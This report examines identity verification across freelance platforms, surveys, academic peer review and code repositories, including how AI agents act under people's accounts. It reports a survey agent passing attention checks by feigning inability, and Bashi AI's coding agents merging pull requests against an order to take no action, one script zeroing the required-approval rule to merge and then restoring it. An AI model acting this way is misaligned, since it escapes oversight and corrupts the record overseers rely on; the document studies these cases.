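Freelance platforms can ask for a passport before anyone starts work, which few magazines would attempt. The platforms' experience with North Korean workers is the best evidence of how much this check achieves. North Korea has skilled programmers take remote jobs under false identities and uses their pay to fund its weapons programmes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, cites estimates that this brings in $800 million a year. The workers are human, and many are good at the job, but they use AI to alter photographs, write applications and complete some of the work.

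Some false identities are stolen from real people. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented out stolen identities, which his customers used to get hired through American freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 of them. He also paid people in three US states to host "laptop farms", computers in their homes that workers abroad can log in to so that they appear to be in the country. The FBI (2025) had earlier warned that some of the Americans who help in this way don't know what they are part of. Didenko's scheme helped North Korean workers get jobs at 40 US companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison after he pleaded guilty. Tax and social security records listed much of the workers' income under the names of the theft victims.

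Account rental, in which the named person takes part, gets past different checks. Heiner, a researcher with the cryptocurrency security group Security Alliance, examined chats, scripts and folders belonging to North Korean workers who had begun to recruit "collaborators". They approached people on Upwork, Freelancer and GitHub, through fake job listings and on a website for people with disabilities. The recruits opened accounts or handed over existing ones, and typically kept 20% of the earnings. Some understood the arrangement, but others seem not to have. Ukraine and the Philippines appeared most often in the folders.

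A recruit can register on a platform with her own passport and face, pass all three of NIST's identity-proofing steps, and then let someone else use the account. That person bids for the contracts, writes the code and talks to the clients. Better forgery detection would not help here, because nobody forged anything. A recruit could make the same arrangement with a personhood credential.

According to a chat from September 2024, a recruit whom Heiner calls Ana lost her Upwork account because the man using it had worked for at least 19 hours. Software monitoring the account's activity had detected the long session, which her documents could not have revealed. Shambaugh had used the same kind of clue with MJ Rathbun, although a long session can equally mean a team working in shifts.

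Renting an account also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the work. The account holder's papers are real, so a client who receives bad work can find her, but she can't explain the work and may have thought she was helping a remote colleague. Another of the workers used someone else's identity to pose as an architect from Illinois and delivered plans to a construction company, claiming to follow the state's residential building standards. If the plans were wrong, the company could blame the person whose name was on them, but no architect was responsible for them.

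In July 2026 the United States and ten other countries, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, issued a joint warning about North Korean IT workers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The warning itself, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), urges platforms to review identity documents strictly and require in-person interviews. It also reports that the workers increasingly use stand-ins to open accounts, sit through job interviews and sometimes meet the employer face to face. An in-person interview with a stand-in does not establish who will do the work.

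The alert's list of warning signs is more useful, because many of the signs concern what happens after registration:

- The name on the payment account differs from the account holder's name.
- Several accounts share one identity document or one internet address.
- The recorded working hours are unnaturally high.
- The person who answers seems to change with the time of day.

None of these signs is proof, because families share internet connections and freelancers travel and change banks. The alert's advice is to look for several signs together.

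American employers must also follow discrimination law when they screen for false identities. Welling and colleagues warn that an employer may not single out applicants by accent, surname or presumed nationality, and should not demand more documents than the employment rules require. They advise applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles. But checking too little is also a legal risk, because US sanctions law can penalise a company that unknowingly paid a North Korean worker.

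### Checks after registration

Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, increased its number of identity-verified freelancers by 22% in 2025, according to its February transparency report (Upwork, 2026). The report gives no total, so the share of freelancers who are verified can't be calculated from it. Verification is largely optional and adds a visible mark to the profile, though Upwork may require it before lifting a restriction. Proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82%, which is encouraging, but the figure covers only accounts that Upwork recognised as bad and would exclude a rented account with a genuine passport and satisfied clients.

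Upwork does not allow unauthorised bots and introduced automated detection of them in 2025, but it doesn't publish how many it has found. A "bot" can be a program that only sends out proposals for a busy human, or an agent that wins the contract and does the work. Upwork doesn't object to all automation, since it plans new reputation signals in 2026 for "clients, freelancers, and AI agents".

Stricter enforcement also catches honest people. In 2025, Upwork received 110,487 appeals against suspensions related to content moderation and upheld about 30% of the appeals. These cases cover far more than identity, but they give some idea of how often contested suspensions on a large platform are mistaken.

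Some companies now repeat the identity check after hiring. According to Constantin (2026), in *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows*, most check a candidate once during recruitment, then pass the new worker to a separate system that issues equipment and passwords. Deel, which handles payroll and hiring for other firms, bought Clarity to run checks through all of these stages. Repeated checks make it harder for someone to pass an interview and then disappear. They work less well if the verified person is willing to return to the camera for each check, as the accomplices who already attend interviews for North Korean workers presumably would.

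False identities are awkward for expert networks, which arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists, because their customers are buying what one particular person knows. By October 2026, demand for people who understood AI had attracted deepfakes and chatbot impostors. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that the networks were adding screening and identity verification, with questions designed to trip up AI avatars. Such questions may well expose a synthetic face, but catching a real person who reads out a chatbot's answers takes someone who knows the subject.

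### How much of this do agents do by themselves?

There is little public evidence of agents getting and completing jobs on freelance platforms without a person directing them. The North Korean workers are people using AI tools, and so was Kaharua. Frelon described an autonomous system but may have made it up. Kai Gritun looked for paid work as an agent, but by writing to maintainers directly rather than through a platform. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this isn't happening, because a client would have little reason to investigate an agent that did good work through a verified account.

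Paid online surveys offer better evidence of what an agent could do. Researchers and polling firms pay large panels of strangers small sums to answer questions, and have long worried about people who click through without reading. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* in PNAS, describing an AI respondent he had built that could complete an entire survey. It was given an invented person's age, education, income and other characteristics, and it remembered its earlier answers so that later ones stayed consistent. It also imitated human reading speed, mouse movements and typing.

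The agent passed 99.8% of the attention checks, questions that survey designers include to catch careless people and simple bots. Some surveys try to expose language models with tasks that are easy for a model and very hard for most people, and the agent often got past these by pretending that it couldn't do them. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, which cost around five cents each, would have been enough to change the apparent leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small partly because those polls were close, and a lopsided race would take many more.

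Westwood's experiment tested whether an agent could fill in a survey convincingly. It did not test whether an agent could join a commercial panel and get paid, or estimate how many current respondents are agents. Westwood argued that the technology to verify human participants exists and that the industry needs the will to use it.

Survey companies have started to combine identity checks with monitoring of how people answer. Prolific, which recruits participants for academic researchers, asks new members for an identity document and a live image of their face. It also offers researchers "authenticity checks", which look for signs that AI produced an answer. The document check makes it harder for one operator to join under a thousand names. Ensuring that verified members answer the surveys themselves is more difficult, because a member can run an agent on her own account and collect the fee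 for surveys she never read.

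## How do false authors and reviewers get past journals and conferences?

Academic journals rarely pay their authors, so they lack even the payments form that tripped up Margaux Blanchard at Wired. They rely on peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field, usually volunteers, who advise whether to publish it. But most publishers require little more than a working email address to submit or review a paper, according to STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a draft report from the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers. Publishers are much stricter with readers. Someone who wants to open a paywalled article normally has to prove a connection to a subscribing institution, for example by logging in through it.

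### Authors, co-authors, reviewers and guest editors

The corresponding author submits the manuscript and answers the journal's messages. This person registers an account, so the journal knows that somebody reads the email. Co-authors often don't have to register, because the corresponding author enters their names and addresses. Many journals also let authors suggest reviewers and supply their contact details. If the details for co-authors and reviewers are false, one person can write a paper, pose as its co-authors and recommend it for publication as its reviewer. A guest editor, who runs a special issue on one theme, can do more damage, because guest editors decide what the journal publishes.

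People have abused all four roles. In *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’*, Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, tells of Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student in Jerusalem who learned that an economics conference in Moldova had accepted a paper he never sent it. The site also spoke to Roger Shouse, a retired American professor. A student he had helped with English listed him as co-author of three papers, though he had not asked for this, and the publisher later retracted all three because someone had manipulated the peer review. An Elsevier journal retracted 47 papers, each accepted on the advice of one illegitimate reviewer report. A Hong Kong university found that a professor had used a former student's email account to edit special issues of two journals. The issues contained nearly 300 articles, which the psychologist Dorothy Bishop described as mostly gobbledegook.

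Much of this fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell places on the list of authors. According to slides hosted by the National Academies, investigators tracked one mill through email addresses whose country domains did not match the authors' affiliations, and identified 1,517 papers in 380 journals. According to the same slides, a suspicious address may not justify a retraction, even with evidence that it belongs to a mill. A journal that checks identities only after publication may therefore be able to do little about what it finds.

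STM asked 12 publishers how identity fraud had worked in the cases they investigated, and invited educated guesses where they had no data. Fake personal email addresses ranked first, dishonest people using their own addresses second, and stolen institutional addresses eighth out of ten. STM inferred that journals could defend themselves by requiring a confirmed institutional identity. But the ranking may show only that fraudsters use the easiest address that works, and free webmail accounts worked almost everywhere.

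### The OpenReview impostors

AI conferences gave fraudsters a reason to put in more effort. Some receive tens of thousands of papers at a single annual deadline and must assign a similar number of reviewers within days. Many recruit those reviewers through open sign-up forms. OpenReview, a nonprofit platform, handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences. Its staff investigated several conferences in early 2024 and again in April 2025, and *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports what they found.

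The staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Typically, a researcher had signed up under another real researcher's name and publication record, then tried to review and praise their own paper. Some people ran several such profiles, and others traded favourable reviews with an accomplice.

All 94 profiles had an email address that its holder had confirmed by clicking a link from OpenReview. Reputable universities hosted 92 of the addresses, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Confirmation established that the user controlled the mailbox. But many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, which can carry a name that resembles someone else's. Software that compares the email domain with the claimed affiliation then finds a match. The university may well have been able to identify the user, but OpenReview could see only the address.

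Another weakness, which Nick Wise described in 2022, is that some universities sell blocks of email addresses to outsiders, and paper mills use them. A reader pointed to it in a comment on Retraction Watch's report of the study.

Nihar Shah, an OpenReview board member, told Retraction Watch that the platform blocked all 94 fake profiles before they could do real damage. He estimated from experience that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. Nobody can observe the true rate, because the 94 include only the impostors whom staff caught after long investigations. Many conferences import their reviewer lists from the previous year, so an impostor who gets through once may be invited every year afterwards.

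Shah and colleagues would rather tie reviewers to papers they have already published. If the account offering to review also submitted those papers, an impostor would have needed control of it when they were submitted. This is much better evidence than a new email address, but first-time reviewers have no earlier papers to link, and those who published elsewhere used a different account. A shared identifier such as ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent number, could connect the accounts, although computer science publishers would have to integrate it more deeply into their systems. For newcomers, they suggest vouching, which the preprint site arXiv already requires of new authors from unverified institutions.

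Other proposals take staff time or reduce reviewers' privacy. Platforms could check profiles created shortly before a deadline more closely, search for duplicates, and compare IP addresses and browser characteristics. Conferences could also assign papers partly at random, which lowers an impostor's chance of getting the paper they want but presumably sends some papers to less suitable reviewers. The study asks universities to watch for email addresses set up to impersonate other people and to let outsiders confirm who owns an address. This work would mostly benefit conferences and journals, though it would also reduce fraud committed in the universities' names.

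### STM's framework

STM released a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025, five months before the OpenReview study, to address the wider problem. The framework came from a working group of publishers and technology companies. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* presents it as a proposal for consultation, and each publisher decides whether to use any of it.

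A journal first assesses risk to decide how sure it needs to be of a person's identity in a particular role. A guest editor would normally have to provide more evidence than a reviewer, and a reviewer more than a co-author. The subject matters too. In SSP's panel discussion *Addressing Research Integrity with Identity Verification* (2025), members of the working group wondered whether cancer research should require stronger checks than seventeenth-century musicology.

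The user then chooses among several ways to meet the required level. In the group's demonstration, an author signs in with a Gmail address and a password, and the site asks for further proof of identity. She picks her university from a list and signs in on its login page, and the university confirms to the journal that she has an account. This method, called federated identity, takes less than a minute. If her university doesn't support it, she can confirm an institutional email address, sign in with ORCID, photograph a passport or arrange to speak to someone at the journal. She can still use Gmail for correspondence.

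Finally, the journal compares the evidence with the level it set, decides whether to let her continue, and records what happens. If people who verified themselves by one method keep turning out to be impostors, the journal should trust that method less.

Northover's slides, *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, list three aims for the framework: individual identity, evidence of work, and accountability, meaning a route to consequences if someone breaks the rules. The methods described in STM's 2024 report of the same title differ a good deal in which of these they provide.

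| Method | Individual identity | Evidence of work | Route to consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal email | Only control of a mailbox | None | None |
| Institutional email | An institution gave someone a mailbox | A link to the institution, but not what kind | The institution can investigate the mailbox |
| Institutional login | As good as the institution's own checks, though it may withhold the name | An affiliation, sometimes with the person's role | The institution can keep a log of logins |
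| ORCID with trust markers | Indirect, through organisations that know the researcher | Jobs, papers or grants that other organisations have confirmed | Through those organisations |
| Passport or driving licence | Strong | None | Strong, because it identifies a legal person |

STM prefers a verified person with no research record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a journal can at least pursue a verified person.

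The aims of individual identity and accountability correspond closely to identity and answerability, two of the five claims about who is behind a submission. Evidence of work shows that the person has done research before, but it doesn't establish involvement, because they may not have done any of the research in the new manuscript. None of the aims covers uniqueness, though a passport check could help establish it if the journal or its supplier compared each passport with those it had already seen.

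### ORCID trust markers

An ORCID number alone proves very little. Shah and colleagues point out that ORCID does not verify its users' identities or stop them from registering twice. Researchers can also enter any job or publication in their records.

Trust markers are entries in an ORCID record that someone other than the researcher has added. With the researcher's permission, a university can confirm that the researcher works there, a publisher can add an article it has published, and a funder can add a grant. The record shows the source of each entry to both human readers and software that queries it (ORCID, 2022), so a journal can ignore entries the researcher typed in and look only at those from organisations it trusts. A dishonest organisation could confirm something false, but its name would be on the entry, and STM notes that ORCID can delete false data and expel members that refuse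 to correct it.

PhysioNet, a site that shares medical datasets, already looks for these markers when it decides whether to give a researcher access, which can speed up approval (*Trust Markers with ORCID*, 2022).

Most researchers, however, don't have the marker that would help a journal most, an affiliation confirmed by their institution. SCImago Labs studied ORCID data from 9,720 institutions and found that these affiliations made up just under 1% of the linked records on average. SCImago presents this as a sign of targeted adoption, but a journal that relied on these markers would have nothing to check for nearly everyone. Markers from publishers may be more common, and ORCID has added a simpler option that lets researchers display a verified email domain even if their institution has no connection to ORCID. That will increase the number of markers, but it also brings back the weakness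 that OpenReview found, since a confirmed university address does not establish whose address it is.

A publication marker confirms only that a journal published the article under that ORCID record, so a paper mill's article could receive a genuine marker if it got through review.

### Who uses the framework?

Hardly anyone had adopted it by 2026. Tim Lloyd, a member of the working group, wrote in April that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. His company, LibLynx, sells identity and access services, so he has a commercial interest in more verification, but STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), published in June, similarly lists identity verification among the tools still in development. In November, STM's website still described the *Researcher Identity* group as active.

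Publishers have moved much faster on checking content. STM (2025) reports that more than 35 of them use its shared screening system, which by September 2025 was examining 125,000 papers a month and stopping about 1,000 suspected of coming from paper mills.

The steps publishers have taken on identity are small. AIP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, has required ORCID numbers from some of its authors for about seven years and wants to extend the rule. ChronosHub, which makes submission software, planned to begin with optional checks, and its *Trust Through Verification* (2025) calls their effect on research integrity "still a hypothesis". Optional checks may show designers where honest authors get stuck, but a fraudster can decline them. The working group wanted publishers to share data on whether verified users commit less fraud, but nobody seems to have published any.

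Competition is part of the reason publishers have been slow to add checks. Ralph Youngen of the American Chemical Society told the SSP panel that the first publisher to add them may lose submissions to journals that don't. He had also noticed that many preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, question authors who give only a Gmail address, but he had yet to see a publisher's site do the same.

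Publishers also disagree about whose identity to check first. Youngen would start with authors, because the publishing process starts with them. Heard, in *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, a presentation from the engineering publisher IEEE, recommends starting with reviewers and editors, because they pose a higher risk of fraud. Heard's order fits the OpenReview cases better, since a fake reviewer can approve papers that an honest one would reject. But reviewers are unpaid and hard to recruit, and a journal that annoys them may struggle to get its papers reviewed.

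The best argument for acting soon comes from Lloyd, who argues that most identity fraud comes from businesses that create identities cheaply and in bulk, so even a small extra expense for each one could make the trade unprofitable. This is plausible for mills that invent people, but less convincing for mills that sell authorship to real researchers, who have their own university logins. According to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025), Hylke Koers, STM's chief information officer, makes the more modest claim that no framework will eliminate fraud, but checks can make it harder to commit and easier to trace.

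### Researchers without an institution

Stricter checks could also shut out honest people. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article about the OpenReview study, a retired researcher who still reviews papers asked what would happen to reviewers who no longer have an institutional email address. Independent scholars may never have had one, and many universities lack the technology for federated logins. Lloyd told the SSP panel that many researchers in India have several affiliations and prefer to use one personal address for everything. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers had no institutional address, and that others strongly preferred not to use theirs.

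STM replies that no single method should be compulsory. Someone without an institution can use ORCID, show a passport or talk to an editor, and journals should ask for no more than the risk justifies. Richard Northover, who coordinated the 2024 report, told Retraction Watch that checks must not be "so restrictive that you would exclude many legitimate scholars".

This is a reasonable reply, and better than a rule that accepts only institutional addresses, but it still gives the worst routes to the people with the fewest advantages. A professor at a large European university can finish in under a minute, while an independent scholar has to hand a passport to a commercial service or wait for an editor to call. These services generally charge for each check, and STM's 2024 report left open whether journals should use them at all, given the cost and the intrusion. A researcher with no affiliation,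 usable document or publications has to rely on the call, which STM treats as a last resort because editorial staff can make only a limited number.

Each alternative way to verify identity gives impostors another option, and they will choose the easiest. If that is a short call with a busy editor, the stronger methods protect very little. A journal could accept the call only for low-risk roles and require more from guest editors, but this would prevent some honest people from becoming guest editors.

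### When the author is real but an agent wrote the paper

Suppose a lecturer with a university login, a full ORCID record and a valid passport tells an agent to produce a paper, glances at the title and submits it. She would pass every check in the framework without lying about who she is. The journal would know whom to contact about the paper, but not that she hadn't read it. Publishers know the human version of this problem, since dishonest people using their own email addresses came second in STM's survey.

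Reviewers may not notice either. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. But a researcher who submitted the successful paper under their own name, without disclosing that an AI wrote it, would have faced no further check.

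A later experiment suggests how many papers AI agents could produce. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 35 human-run laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. The operators provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents produced 936 studies, about 27 per laboratory, and posted them openly on a shared server with their code and data.

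If the head of each laboratory had sent those studies to journals under their own name, the publishers would have had to verify 35 people and review 936 papers. Identity checks can easily handle such growth in submissions but do nothing to slow it, because a person needs to pass only occasionally, however much they submit. The agents in the study also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. A reader could use it to check a result without knowing who the author was, although this worked partly because the experiments were small and ran entirely on computers.

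Some newer rules allow an agent to do the work as long as a person takes responsibility for it. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, requires human authors with ORCID numbers, who promise that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy. Authors don't have to disclose what the AI did, and the site provides a guide that agents can follow to prepare a manuscript. GenRxiv is right to ask for a promise about human involvement, but it can't tell whether authors kept that promise, and anyone can create an ORCID record.

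The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on penalties. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a low-quality AI-generated paper may lead the conference to reject all its authors' other submissions, including those of co-authors who knew nothing about it. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to read whatever is submitted under their names. But the penalty depends on the names being real, because an invented co-author has no other submissions to reject. ICML also allows reviewers to use language models quite broadly if the authors consent, so even a verified reviewer may not have done all of the reviewing.

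## When an agent uses a real person's account, who made the decision?

A lecturer who submits an agent's paper under her own name still submits it herself, but some programmers leave even that step to their agents. These agents run on the programmers' computers, logged in as them, and can open a pull request or approve and merge a colleague's. The record shows the programmer's name beside every step, so nobody reading it later can tell which steps the programmer took.

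Adam Manji, technical lead of the London startup Bashi AI, tried to answer this question for his own account. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), he reconstructs twelve weeks of his company's work and finds that he can't say which approvals were his own decisions.

### Bashi AI's approvals

Bashi AI makes software that credit funds use to analyse borrowers' confidential documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a firm controls its systems and data. The auditor would expect someone to authorise, test and approve each change to the software. As evidence, the company used GitHub to enforce a common rule that a change could enter the main version of the code only if it had passed the automated tests and an account other than the author's had approved it.

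The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Some sessions wrote code, one merged finished work, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub login, and no agent had its own account.

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent, such as a line crediting it as co-author. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from his account, where agents opened nearly all requests. Together these make 657, or 84% of the total. His inference looks sound, since he later traced 330 of the 342 unmarked requests he could check to the sessions that opened them.

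From 3 October, GitHub enforced the rule without interruption. Over the next two weeks the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, and every one had a valid approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker. In those 57, an agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

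### Matching the transcripts to GitHub's records

GitHub records which account approved a pull request, which version it approved and when. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine, including the commands the agent ran. Manji searched about 2,240 of these files for commands that approve or merge a pull request, whether the agent had typed them directly, called a script or looped over a list. He matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waits for tests to finish. When he checked 30 matches by hand, 29 were right. The other matched a merge to a command that had been stopped, but a later agent command had made the merge.

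The team had begun working under the rule on 28 September. Between then and the end of the study, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted all 86. Agents also carried out at least 310 of the 317 merges made through his account.

A match shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that it should. Manji made some of the decisions himself and told a session to pass them on. He left others to sessions he had told to review the code critically. Both kinds of decision produced the same command and the same entry on GitHub, and he kept no record of which was which. He describes the split as "unknown, not merely unrecorded by the platform". He may have made many of the 71 approval decisions himself, but neither he nor an auditor can now identify them.

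| Step | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | An agent took part | How much of it the agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | An agent reviewed it | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | Which account and which session did so | Nothing further |
| Merging | Which account did so, and usually which session or script | On whose instruction |

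Manji's written instructions show what he asked each session to do, but they don't reliably fill the gap because the agents didn't always follow them. In August he told a research agent to report back and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, and he found out only through a routine query. He later collected 45 standing corrections to his agents' behaviour. Technical barriers fully enforced three of them, while 35 were only text that a later session might not read.

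Manji's agents could also switch the rule off, because they had the administrator rights of his login. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

The engineers' own approvals are harder to attribute than they look. One engineer, whom Manji calls E1, told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. E1 then read their findings and decided whether to post them. That is a real human decision, but Manji knows about it only because he asked, since he had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

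### What Manji recommends

Manji would give agents their own identities and reserve approval for people. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. A team also has to exclude agents' approvals from the required count. It can do this by requiring approval from a "code owner" and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still write, comment and merge, but they couldn't supply the required approval or change the rule.

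He also wants a record of who made each decision, and it has to come through a channel that agents can't use. If an agent writes "the lead approved this" in a comment, that is only the agent's assertion. Finally, a team should say what an approval means. At Bashi AI, according to E1, it meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line.

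These are sensible proposals, but Bashi AI hadn't tried most of them. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account.

The study covers one repository at one firm with three engineers, and the rule was in full force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed, who may have softened their criticism. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts. His position probably makes him more credible on the central finding, since he had good reason to want his company's approvals to mean what they appeared to mean. The 27% figure can't be generalized to other firms, but the ambiguity could arise wherever agents use people's logins, because it doesn't depend on anything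 unusual about Bashi AI.

### Sign-off lines

An institution could instead ask people to declare their part in the work. The Linux kernel has done something like this since 2004 with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that a contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to each patch, and maintainers who pass the patch on add their own lines. The DCO was written to establish where code came from, so a contributor can truthfully sign it without understanding the code.

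The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* goes further. Agents must not add the sign-off line, because only humans can legally certify the DCO, and the person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it.

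Enforcement would be difficult because a sign-off is a line of text that software can add as easily as a person can. A maintainer can't tell who added it, just as GitHub couldn't tell who had decided on Manji's approvals. The sign-off is still useful after something goes wrong, because a contributor whose name is on it can hardly claim that nobody told them they were responsible.

Until October 2026, the kernel project also asked for an "Assisted-by" line on patches made with AI. In a July discussion on the developers' mailing list, *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), one participant argued that nobody could enforce this, because people can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and no definite proof exists. Some maintainers also did not want the line. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioned at least one who removed it from patches before applying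 them.

The developers then decided to drop the requirement. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the personal blog LPAR, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but in the cover letter that introduces it and not in the permanent history. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI introduced a particular defect. That is a loss for anyone who later wants to study AI's effect on the kernel. It matters less for the question of who decided, because the line named a kind of tool and gave no information about the person using it. In another message from the July discussion, Brauner (2026) quotes a mock example that comes closer to what a maintainer would like to know, though few contributors would volunteer it: "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

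### Markers and fingerprints

Coding tools add co-author lines without relying on anyone's declaration, but the lines are optional and their defaults change. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Microsoft's code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot, GitHub's assistant, in three consecutive releases. At Bashi AI, some of Manji's sessions added co-author lines and others didn't. A co-author line is therefore fair evidence that an agent took part, but a missing one is very weak evidence that no agent did.

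Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that shows the position this leaves a maintainer in. The developer of an open-source media player received a pull request with no agent's marker that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. He closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor maintained that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the public record doesn't show who was right.

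Researchers have tried to identify agents by their habits instead. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a model on 33,580 pull requests to tell five agents apart. The model used 41 features of each request, such as the length of its description and how its changes were spread across files. Its F1 score, which combines how often its answers were right with how many of each agent's requests it found, was 97.2%. It recognised only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, which had just 458 in the data.

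Every pull request in the study came from one of five known agents, and the model only had to identify which one. Its high overall score therefore doesn't show that it can spot an agent behind a human account, and a maintainer usually wants to know whether an agent was involved at all.

In August, Ghaleb addressed that question in *AgenTag* (2026) by adding 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removing the explicit markers. The new model reached an F1 score of 0.89 on equal numbers of human and agent requests. Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code.

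Real projects don't receive equal numbers of commits from agents and people. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, of which agents had made 5.9%. Their best detector usually gave an agent's commit a higher score than a person's, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from agents. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 commits would include about 59 from agents. The detector would flag 88 commits, 29 from agents and 59 from people, and miss the other 30 agent commits. A maintainer who treated each flag as proof would make about two false accusations for every agent commit caught.

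The main sign that an agent had written a commit was the length of the message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, one detector did little better than chance at recognising Claude Code. People's messages have also been growing longer, which will make length less useful for telling them apart from agents. Detectors performed poorly on agents missing from their training data, and their accuracy on Copilot fell and recovered within about a year as the format of its messages changed.

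In the first study, Ghaleb acknowledges that people could imitate human patterns, but expects evasion to be rare because it would take sophisticated knowledge of the method. This seems optimistic, because the signal lies mostly in the wording of a tool's messages, which vendors and users change all the time without trying to hide anything. Someone who wanted to hide an agent would probably find it easier to change that wording than to remove traces from the code. The detectors also haven't been properly tested against deliberate concealment. The agents' commits in Horikawa and colleagues' study had originally carried markers, and people who conceal their agents may behave differently.

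Even a perfect detector of AI-generated code couldn't establish who decided to submit a patch, because the patch's style is the same whether the account's owner checked every line or doesn't know it exists.

### Recordings of the session

A recording of the working session can be better evidence of who made the decision, because it may contain the person's own instructions. If somebody asked an agent to fix a particular bug, questioned its first attempt and then told it to submit the second, the transcript would be good evidence that they were involved, whereas GitHub would have only the submitted fix.

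But transcripts are incomplete evidence. Manji's contained the commands his agents issued and the reviews they wrote, but not what he had read on his screen, what he had decided elsewhere, or anything done through GitHub's website. A long gap before an approval could mean that he was reading the code or that he was away from his computer.

Recordings also have to be kept and to reach the people who need them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none for the first eight weeks of his study, and a defect might not be found for six months. Even if the files still existed, they would be on the contributor's own computer, and an outside project would have to trust that nobody had edited them or left some out. Many people would refuse, with good reason, to hand them over, because a session can contain passwords, clients' documents and private conversations. Reading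 them would also take a lot of work, as Manji's agents produced more than 2,000 active session files in about a month. Recordings work best for an organisation that investigates its own agents, as the AI Security Institute did after its test agents reached myNetwork.

### Who repairs the work afterwards?

Activity after a merge might also show what part a person played, since someone who cares about a change is likely to come back when it breaks. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents and compared them with 5,044 from people in the same popular projects.

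For each merged request, the researchers looked for a later one that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Many such pairs are unrelated, so two of the researchers classified a sample by whether the second request directly repaired the first, and an AI model classified the rest. The model's classifications agreed with a human's about as well as the two humans' agreed with each other.

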